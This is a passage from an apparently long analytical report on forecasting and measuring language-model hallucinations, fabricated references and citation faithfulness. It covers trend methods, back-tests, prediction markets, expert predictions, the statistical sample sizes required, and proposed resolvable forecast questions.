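The imaginary product in that section found the right text 80% of the time and got 10.4% of answers wrong. Suppose a forecaster expects that in a year it will find the right text 90% of the time, misread 2% of what it finds, and answer wrongly in 30% of the cases where it doesn't find the right text. The forecaster would then predict that 4.8% of answers will be wrong (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3).

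| If this part doesn't improve after all | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Finding the text stays at 80% | 7.6% |
| Misreading stays at 3% | 5.7% |
| Wrong answers after a failed search stay at 40% | 5.8% |

The forecaster should spend the most effort on the first estimate, because a mistake there does the most damage.

Splitting a score into even two components can change a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.1 on FACTS Search because it declined fewer questions. Both models were right on about 88% of the questions they attempted. If that accuracy stays the same, the share of questions not answered correctly can't fall below about 12%, even if a later model attempts every question. Extending the overall trend in log-odds would forecast 9% by November 2026.

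The opposite happened with o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, where a forecast based on accuracy would have missed the sharp fall in wrong answers that OpenAI reported. o4-mini attempted 99% of the questions and got 76% of those wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 48% and got 54% of those wrong. Fewer attempts alone would have cut the share of all questions answered wrongly from 75% to about 36%, but the share fell to 26%.

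Component forecasts can fail because the parts aren't independent. Training a model to decline more often will probably also change which questions it attempts, and therefore how often its answers are wrong. Component forecasts also need data that few tests collect. FACTS Search, for example, separates wrong answers from declined questions, but it can't show whether a failure came from the search or the reading.

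### How long does a known failure last?

Survival analysis comes from medicine, where researchers use it to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis. Forecasters can use it here to estimate how long a documented fault in language models, such as inventing references, lasts before new models mostly stop showing it.

The method can include faults that haven't disappeared yet. Suppose researchers follow ten faults. Two disappear after six months. Two others were published only nine months ago, so nobody knows whether they will last a year. Two of the remaining six disappear at twelve months. The estimated share that survives a year is 8/10 × 4/6, or 53%. Counting the six that haven't disappeared would give 60%, because it would treat the two recent faults as if they had already lasted the full year.

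Queen and Zou have the closest thing to a suitable dataset. Most of the 50 findings they tested had expired or weakened considerably within 15 months of publication. Expiry rates were similar across the topics for which they give figures. Five of nine findings about reasoning had expired, as had six of eleven about flattery and deception.

Their results can give a rough starting probability that a newly documented fault will expire. If 44% of findings had expired by September 2026, a forecaster might start near 44% for a similar period, then adjust for the type of fault. Simple failures of capability tended to expire, while invented package names and errors on niche subjects had only weakened.

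This method suits citation errors poorly for three reasons. A fault can come back, as it did when newer models without search began citing more invented mathematics papers. The result also depends on the threshold researchers choose, and a model that fabricates 10% of its references may pass it without being safe to use. The earliest model that Queen and Zou tested dates from July 2024, so a fault documented in 2023 might have faded well before their first measurement.

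Better estimates would require researchers to repeat the same experiments whenever a company releases a model. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* proposes this for safety research and says few people do it because the work rarely leads to a full publication and old code can be hard to run on a new model. It argues that the main bottleneck is finding someone who can analyse the results competently, and that a trusted undergraduate could do this.

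### Surveys, tournaments and markets

Human forecasters can consider information that isn't in any chart, such as a company's plan to change how its product handles quotations. Surveys ask people for their opinions once. Forecasting tournaments score people on accuracy and prediction markets let them bet, so both give people more reason to update their forecasts when they learn something new. All three methods work only if the participants know something relevant and the question measures what the reader cares about.

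Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) asked whether OpenAI would improve on the original GPT-4 by that much before July 2025. It resolved No. The 65 forecasters had put the chance at 10%, but the community's baseline score was −85.7, where a constant forecast of 50% would score zero. The community must therefore have leaned towards Yes for at least part of the time, so the 10% mostly reflects a late correction.

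The deadline also mattered. Five weeks after it passed, OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking, which, according to the company's own chart, made major errors in about a quarter as many answers as GPT-4o. The question used a different comparison, but this shows how a forecast can be roughly right about the size of an improvement and wrong about its date.

Questions about whether hallucinations will be "fixed" are less useful to a forecaster. Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* stood at 5% in June 2025. Its *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* fell from 58% in November 2024 to 40% in February 2026, even though several error rates had fallen in between. The person who created these markets decides what counts as fixed, so traders are partly betting on that person's standards.

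A market tied to a test avoids this problem. Manifold's *Before 2027, will OpenAI release a frontier model* is a market on whether a new OpenAI model without internet access will decline SimpleQA questions at least five times as often as it answers them wrongly. In April 2026 it stood at 59%, but it had only about five traders, so the price is weak evidence of what informed people think.

The early evidence was mixed. According to the market page, gpt-5-thinking gave eight wrong answers for each question it declined. But the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini had already declined twice as many questions as it got wrong, so OpenAI evidently knew how to train a more cautious model. Later results make No more likely. Declining five questions for each wrong answer would give a hallucination rate of 17% by AA-Omniscience's definition, if no answers are partly correct. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate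 of 59% on that test in November 2026. The two tests use different questions, but a gap that large suggests OpenAI would need a sharp change within a few weeks for the market to resolve Yes.

### Back-testing the methods

A back-test pretends that it is some earlier date, makes a forecast from what people knew then, and compares it with what happened. FACTS Grounding offers an unusually clean case. Cheng and colleagues dated their results 10 December 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 the next day. These are the forecasts that several methods would have given for its score of 76.2%:

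| Method | Forecast | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds trend through GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 44% | 32 points |
| Same score as GPT-5.1 | 50% | 26 points |
| Log-odds trend through GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 59% | 17 points |
| Curve fitted to the Epoch index for 13 models | 61% | 15 points |
| Same score as OpenAI's best model so far | 70% | 7 points |

Every forecast was too low. The short trend was the least accurate, even compared with assuming no change, because it extended the drop from GPT-5.1's bad result into a continuing decline. The last method did best, but choosing it after seeing the answer would be cheating. A fair comparison would need many such cases, with the methods fixed in advance.

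The Epoch forecast also had an unfair advantage because it used GPT-5.2's own position on the index, which nobody could have known on 10 December. That position came from Epoch's current table, which includes models released well into 2026. A strict back-test would use an archived copy of the index and a forecast of GPT-5.2's position on it.

For each method, the forecaster can use data up to the end of 2025 and hold back everything later:

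- For a trend, fit only scores that were public by then, not scores that researchers later published for older models. Compare the result with a forecast of no change.
- For general capability, fit the curve without one company, then predict that company's models. This tests whether the method works across companies.
- For components, forecast the share of questions attempted and the accuracy on those separately, and check whether the combined forecast beats a trend in the overall error rate.
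- For survival analysis, use only models released by the end of 2025 to predict which faults will have expired in the models of 2026.
- For markets and tournaments, record the forecast on a date chosen in advance. The final price before a question closes is a much easier forecast.

Forecasters can fill fewer gaps in the old data once models are retired. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) re-examines its own researchers' results on how models interpret prompts. By 17 August 2026, ten of the fifteen models it named could no longer be queried.

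### Choosing a method

A forecast for two years ahead can't rely much on how today's leading model behaves, because leads have usually been short. According to Epoch AI's history of its index, GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, but the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted little more than three months.

This ranking by horizon is a judgement based on how the methods handled the cases above, since one back-test can't settle the order.

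| Horizon | Best | Next best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next release | The company's range of recent scores | Components | Trend through two points |
| One to two years | Components | General capability, for search | Trend through two points |
| Three years or more | Judgement, starting from survival rates | Components | Any trend line |

The choice also depends on the kind of error:

| Error | Method to try first | Reason |
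|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference, without search | General capability and model size | Larger models recall more real papers |
| Fabricated reference, with search | Components | The rate depends on whether the product looks references up |
| Unsupported citation | Components | Search and reading fail for different reasons |
| Altered quotation | Judgement about product design | Copying quotations with software could remove most errors at once |
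| Addition to a supplied document | The company's range of recent scores | General ability has been a poor guide |
| Overstated finding | Judgement | The main series ends in early 2025 |

Trend extrapolation isn't the first choice for any of these errors, mainly because there is too little data. It could become the first choice for unsupported additions if Google keeps FACTS Grounding and its judges the same for several more releases, though the best scores may already be too close to the ceiling set by the judges.

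## How can a forecast about faithfulness be made checkable?

A forecast is checkable if people who disagree about AI would still agree, after the deadline, on whether it came true. Most of the best-known forecasts about hallucinations don't meet this standard. A fair reader could call several of them right or wrong, depending on which errors count.

### What people predicted

In June 2023, a professor in New Delhi asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about chatbots that invent recipe ingredients. Altman said he expected the problem to be in "a much, much better place" within "a year and a half, two years", and that "at that point we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will…*).

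Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the chatbot company Inflection AI, went further, telling the Economic Club of New York in October 2023 that "probably in the next two years" developers would "largely eliminate hallucinations entirely". "Largely" and "entirely" are different standards, so people could disagree about whether the forecast came true. A former Google researcher's forecast in Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) is even harder to score, because a problem can be solvable without anyone having solved it.

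The sceptics were no more precise. At the start of 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted with high confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that hallucinations would "continue to haunt generative AI", but he gave no threshold. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct and wrote that GPT-5 "didn't solve hallucinations".

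Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an argument but no date. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he says that every token a model writes has some chance of taking the answer off course, so the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with length. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes one of his slides on the problem: "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

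Here is how the four fare under different readings, using results from earlier sections.

| Forecast | Reading | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, by June 2025 | Free ChatGPT invents far fewer references | 55% with GPT-3.5, 20% with GPT-4o, on different topics | Right |
| | ChatGPT improves on GPT-4, which subscribers already had | 18% with GPT-4, 20% with GPT-4o | Wrong |
| | People stop talking about hallucinations | They didn't | Wrong |
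| Suleyman, by October 2025 | Major errors in ChatGPT's answers become rare | 20.6% of answers with GPT-4o, 4.8% with gpt-5-thinking | Arguable |
| | Chatbots answer news questions reliably | Significant problems in 45% of answers | Wrong |
| Marcus, during 2025 | Models still hallucinate | Every test found errors | Right |
| | Models hallucinate about as often as before | 12.7% of claims with o3, 4.5% with gpt-5-thinking | Wrong |
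| LeCun, no date | Long answers turn into nonsense | Pages supported 78% to 94% of citations in long reports | Wrong |
| | Long answers usually contain an error | The same figures | Probably right |

The evidence on public attention is the clearest. On 4 June 2025, almost exactly two years after Altman spoke, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) described a US health department report that cited nonexistent studies and a newspaper's summer reading list that attributed invented books to real authors.

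Suleyman's forecast is closest to correct on a narrower reading. Queen and Zou found that invented references in short literature reviews had mostly disappeared by September 2026, but that was eleven months after his deadline, and invented references are only one kind of error.

#### Do errors compound?

LeCun's formula is the first section's formula for errors per answer, applied to tokens instead of claims. If each token had a 1% chance of ruining an answer, a 2,000-token report would be free of ruinous errors about twice in a billion attempts. Models routinely write usable reports of that length, so either the risk per token is tiny or the assumptions are wrong. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption".

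Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions: the risk of error is constant, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. The third matters most for models that check their work. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and, once off course, a 10% chance per step of getting back. The chance that it is on course levels off at about 91% (0.10 ÷ 0.11).

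Recovery helps less once the answer is written, because a false sentence stays there unless the model removes it. If 94% of citations are good and errors are independent, a report with 30 citations has only a 16% chance of having no bad ones. So LeCun's argument doesn't forecast collapse well, but its concern is fair for anyone who needs every sentence to be right. Whether the problem is "fixable" depends on whether search and automatic checking count as a major redesign, which the slide doesn't specify.

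The linguist Emily Bender made a more useful prediction in O'Brien's article. She said that even if models improved, the remaining failures would likely be harder for readers to notice. The shift from invented sources towards real sources that don't support the claim fits this prediction well. So do two cases in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026: a book about AI and truth that contained invented or misattributed quotations, and a reporter covering AI who lost a job for publishing AI-invented quotes. But a few cases can't show that errors in general are harder to notice, which would take a test of how often and how quickly readers find them.

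### What does a question have to fix?

The same vagueness has caused problems in prediction markets. The creator of Manifold's market on whether hallucinations will be "fixed" by the end of 2028 first wrote that it would resolve No if the creator could copy a prompt and get a hallucination. The creator later commented that they would accept either a claim by OpenAI of 99% fewer hallucinations or a "reputable article" reporting a reduction of 95% or more. A model could easily meet the 95% standard and still hallucinate on a copied prompt. In the companion market for 2025, a trader asked whether the reduction was relative to the original GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or the previous model.

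Other markets leave the decision to someone's impression. Manifold's *AI honesty #1* resolves on its creator's "subjective impression" or on good performance on some "reasonable benchmark". Manifold's *SOTA AI systems still regularly "hallucinate" incorrect solutions to problems* defines what counts more clearly, including a citation to a nonexistent book but excluding ordinary mistakes. But it defines "regularly" as often enough that "it matters", without giving a rate.

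A study of how often models invent software packages is a much better template. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on five leading models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The researchers published their plan in advance and later published a log of every departure from it. They collected 199,840 answers, checked package names against two official registries using two methods for each, and reported errors both per package mentioned and per answer. The newer models clustered at the level of the best commercial models of 2024, so the weaker models had caught up but the best result had hardly changed.

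Even that design can give a wrong result if someone repeats it later, because an attacker may by then have registered an invented name, which the registry would then list as real. A question that runs for a year or two should therefore specify a saved copy of the registry.

#### Task and search

The question should include the exact prompt, or a method for writing new prompts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* notes that existing studies prompt models for citations and then count the fake ones, without measuring how often models cite unprompted. A forecast about "citations in ChatGPT" could refer to requested citations or unprompted ones. The question should also specify whether search is on, off or left to the product, since a model might pass with search and fail without it.

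#### Model and date

A deadline for publishing a study is a poor substitute for a model's release date, because new studies can test old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* found that a tenth of the 2026 publications it examined tested models at least 1,295 days (about three and a half years) old. A forecast question that accepted any study published in 2028 could therefore be resolved using results from a 2024 model.

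A forecast also needs to specify more than the model's name. Wolfrath and colleagues stress that repeating such work depends on the exact version, the access date and the prompts. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of automated citation checkers, ran two Anthropic models in May and again in September 2026, with the same model name, prompt and settings, to measure whether their behaviour had changed.

Because companies withdraw old models, anyone planning a comparison for 2028 should collect and save the baseline answers now. Saved answers also let other people check the analysis. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* audited seven of its own claims and assumptions, found that only one remained strongly supported, and identified every failure without collecting new data.

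#### Unit, refusals and judge

A forecast of "half as many errors" should say whether it counts errors by claim, citation or whole answer. It also needs a minimum answer rate, or a model could pass by declining nearly everything. It is just as important to specify whether the forecast is about accuracy or wrong answers. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, but its accuracy was no higher.

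The judge should stay the same, but a fixed judge can become less accurate as the material changes. In *HALLMARK*, every model used as a checker raised far more false alarms on real papers from 2024 and 2025 than on those from 2021 to 2023. A checker frozen in 2026 might therefore reject good references to papers from 2028 because they postdate its training data. People need to confirm the flagged items and read a sample of the rest.

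### How many claims are enough?

A common standard is 80% power, which means that if the improvement is real, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the number of independent claims needed from each model is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates.

| Older model | Newer model | Claims needed per model |
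|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |

Detecting a drop in error rate from 2% to 1% takes more than ten times as many claims as detecting a drop from 20% to 10%. Many of the tests in earlier sections were large enough for the models of 2023 but would be too small for a model that makes one error per hundred claims.

If a model makes no errors in 300 references, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would get through 300 without an error about 5% of the time (0.99^300). After a perfect score, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of references, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 references in a row without an error.

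The textbook margin of error is unreliable when errors are rare. For zero errors in 300, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to be perfect. For one error in 100, it gives a range from about −1% to 3%, while an exact calculation gives 0.03% to 5.4%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the textbook method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

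#### Claims from the same answer

All these numbers assume independent claims, but errors tend to cluster within an answer. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of claims from each answer, and ICC measures how alike those claims are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). The correction can be large even when the ICC is small. *AMEL* (2026), a study of whether earlier messages sway AI judges, had 8,387 scores from 63 items, or about 133 per item. With an ICC of 0.066, those scores carried about as much information as 870 independent ones.

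If the intraclass correlation (ICC) for claims in cited answers is 0.2, detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% takes about 4,200 claims when raters check five from each answer, but about 11,100 when they check 20. Raters therefore have far fewer claims to check if they sample a few from many answers than if they check every claim in a few answers.

Asking each question several times also helps, because it averages out randomness in the model's answers. In a worked example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), asking each question ten times instead of once lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. But repetition can't make up for a narrow choice of questions.

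### Which indicators are worth watching?

A developer can improve most of these numbers without making answers more useful, so it helps to know the cheap route for each.

| Indicator | What it measures | Cheap way to improve it | Level in recent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | Whether sources exist | Cite only famous works | Near zero on broad topics; 10% or more of responses on biomedical passages without search |
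| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Whether sources back the answer | Add easy claims, or cite simpler sources | About 160 per 1,000 real citations on hard biomedical questions |
| Altered quotations | Whether the words are exact | Quote less often | Near zero for several models when told to copy; unknown in everyday use since 2025 |
| Gap between scores with and without search | How much the product depends on search | Do worse without search | 16 and 30 points for the two models on HalluHard |
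| Wrong answers as a share of all answers | How often users get something false | Decline more questions | Roughly 20% to 25% for OpenAI's recent models on hard questions without search |
| Errors weighted by severity | How much harm errors could do | Label more errors as minor | Few comparable measurements |
| Minutes needed to verify an answer | What checking costs the user | Write less | Almost no measurements |

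Fabricated references will probably decline before other errors do, because ordinary software can look up a title and developers can train against the result. For the same reason, the fabrication rate is becoming a less informative measure. Another good score shows little when a model can search and the topic is broad, though the rate still separates models well when search is off. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* also found that models usually made up new references instead of repeating fakes already in the literature, so a list of known fakes wouldn't catch most of them.

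The rate of wrong answers can also fall quickly, sometimes within one release, if a developer trains a model to decline to answer more often. The rate of unsupported claims should change more slowly, because it depends on search, reading and writing together. That makes it the best single indicator for the next few years, although it takes more work to check.

The gap between scores with and without search is useful for diagnosis but a bad target, because it shrinks if a model learns more facts or if search gets worse. Any report of the gap should include both scores.

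Weighting errors by severity can reverse a trend. Suppose an older model makes 20 minor errors and 2 major ones, and a newer model makes 8 minor and 4 major. Total errors fall from 22 to 12, but if a major error counts as much as ten minor ones, the weighted total rises from 40 to 48. Evaluators have to choose the weights before they see the answers, because otherwise they could pick weights that favor the trend they want.

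Omissions should be counted separately from unsupported claims. Axios describes a Yale study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out details such as how long a patient's symptoms had lasted. Such a note can mislead a doctor even if every claim in it is supported.

Verification time is the hardest to measure and perhaps the closest to what users care about. If an answer has 20 claims and each takes two minutes to check, a careful reader needs 40 minutes, whether the error rate is 10% or 1%. Showing the exact source sentence beside each claim might cut each check to 20 seconds and the total to about seven minutes. A test of verification time should include some known errors and count how many readers catch. Otherwise, a model whose polished writing persuaded people to stop checking would get the best score.

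### Three model questions

These questions cover references, support and quotations. For the questions on references and support, the model tested is the one that ranks highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index on the test date among models on sale to the public. Choosing the model by a rule stops anyone from testing ten models and reporting only the one that happened to score best. If Epoch AI has dropped the index, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index replaces it.

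The person asking the question pays for the test and publishes the prompts, answers and saved web pages afterwards. If nobody runs the test within a month of its scheduled date, the question is void.

| | References | Support | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the model invent fewer than 5% of its biomedical references? | Will the 2028 model make at most half as many unsupported claims as the 2027 model? | Will free chatbots get fewer than 2% of their news quotations wrong? |
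| Test date | 1 October 2027 | 15 January 2027 and 15 January 2028 | 1 June 2028 |
| Task | Supply the missing reference for 2,000 passages, each originally citing a paper at least three years old | Answer questions about research papers, half of them obscure, and cite sources; 600 private questions, with 300 drawn at random for each date | Answer 1,000 news questions per chatbot; the prompt doesn't mention quotations |
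| Settings | Default reasoning, search off | Default reasoning, search on | Free ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity as users find them |
| Unit | 1,000 references drawn at random | Five factual claims drawn at random from each answer; a claim with no citation counts as unsupported | One quotation from each of 250 answers per chatbot |
| Refusals | The model must answer at least 1,500 passages, or the result is No | The 2028 model must answer at least 270 questions, or the result is No | Void if any chatbot gives fewer than 250 answers with quotations |
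| Judge | Software searches catalogues; two librarians look for anything unmatched | The same raters judge both sets in 2028, mixed together and without model names | Software searches the saved page; two journalists review every mismatch and check every speaker |
| Yes if | 38 or fewer are fabricated | The newer model's unsupported share is half the older one's or less | 12 or fewer of the 1,000 are altered, missing or credited to the wrong person |

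In all three, a third person settles any disagreement between raters. The thresholds of 38 and 12 are the largest counts that would rule out true rates of 5% and 2%, respectively, with 95% confidence. A model whose true rate is just below 5% or 2% will therefore usually fail the corresponding test.

On references, the best evidence for Yes is that larger models recall more obscure papers and developers have learned to train models to abstain. The rules let a model skip a quarter of the passages, so it can leave out many of its worst guesses. But Claude Opus 4.8 skipped about half in the 2026 test and still invented roughly one in five of the references it gave. The results on software packages also support No, because the best models barely improved in two years.

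Developers have more ways to improve on the support question. They could help a model open PDFs, retrieve better pages or attach a citation to every claim, without training it to read better. Google halved wrong answers on FACTS Search between two releases. But a year may bring only a few major releases, and faithfulness to a supplied document has sometimes got worse from one release to the next. If the true rates were 20% and 10% and the ICC were 0.2, chance could easily put the measured ratio anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.64, so a result close to the threshold would be weak evidence of which side the true ratio is on.

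Quotations are the easiest of the three to fix, because a company could have software copy the words from the page. Several models already copy almost perfectly when told to. It's unclear whether companies will do this in free products, where few users check quotations and users may prefer a smoother paraphrase. Copying also wouldn't stop a chatbot from naming the wrong speaker, and with only 12 errors allowed in 1,000, a few such mistakes could decide the result.
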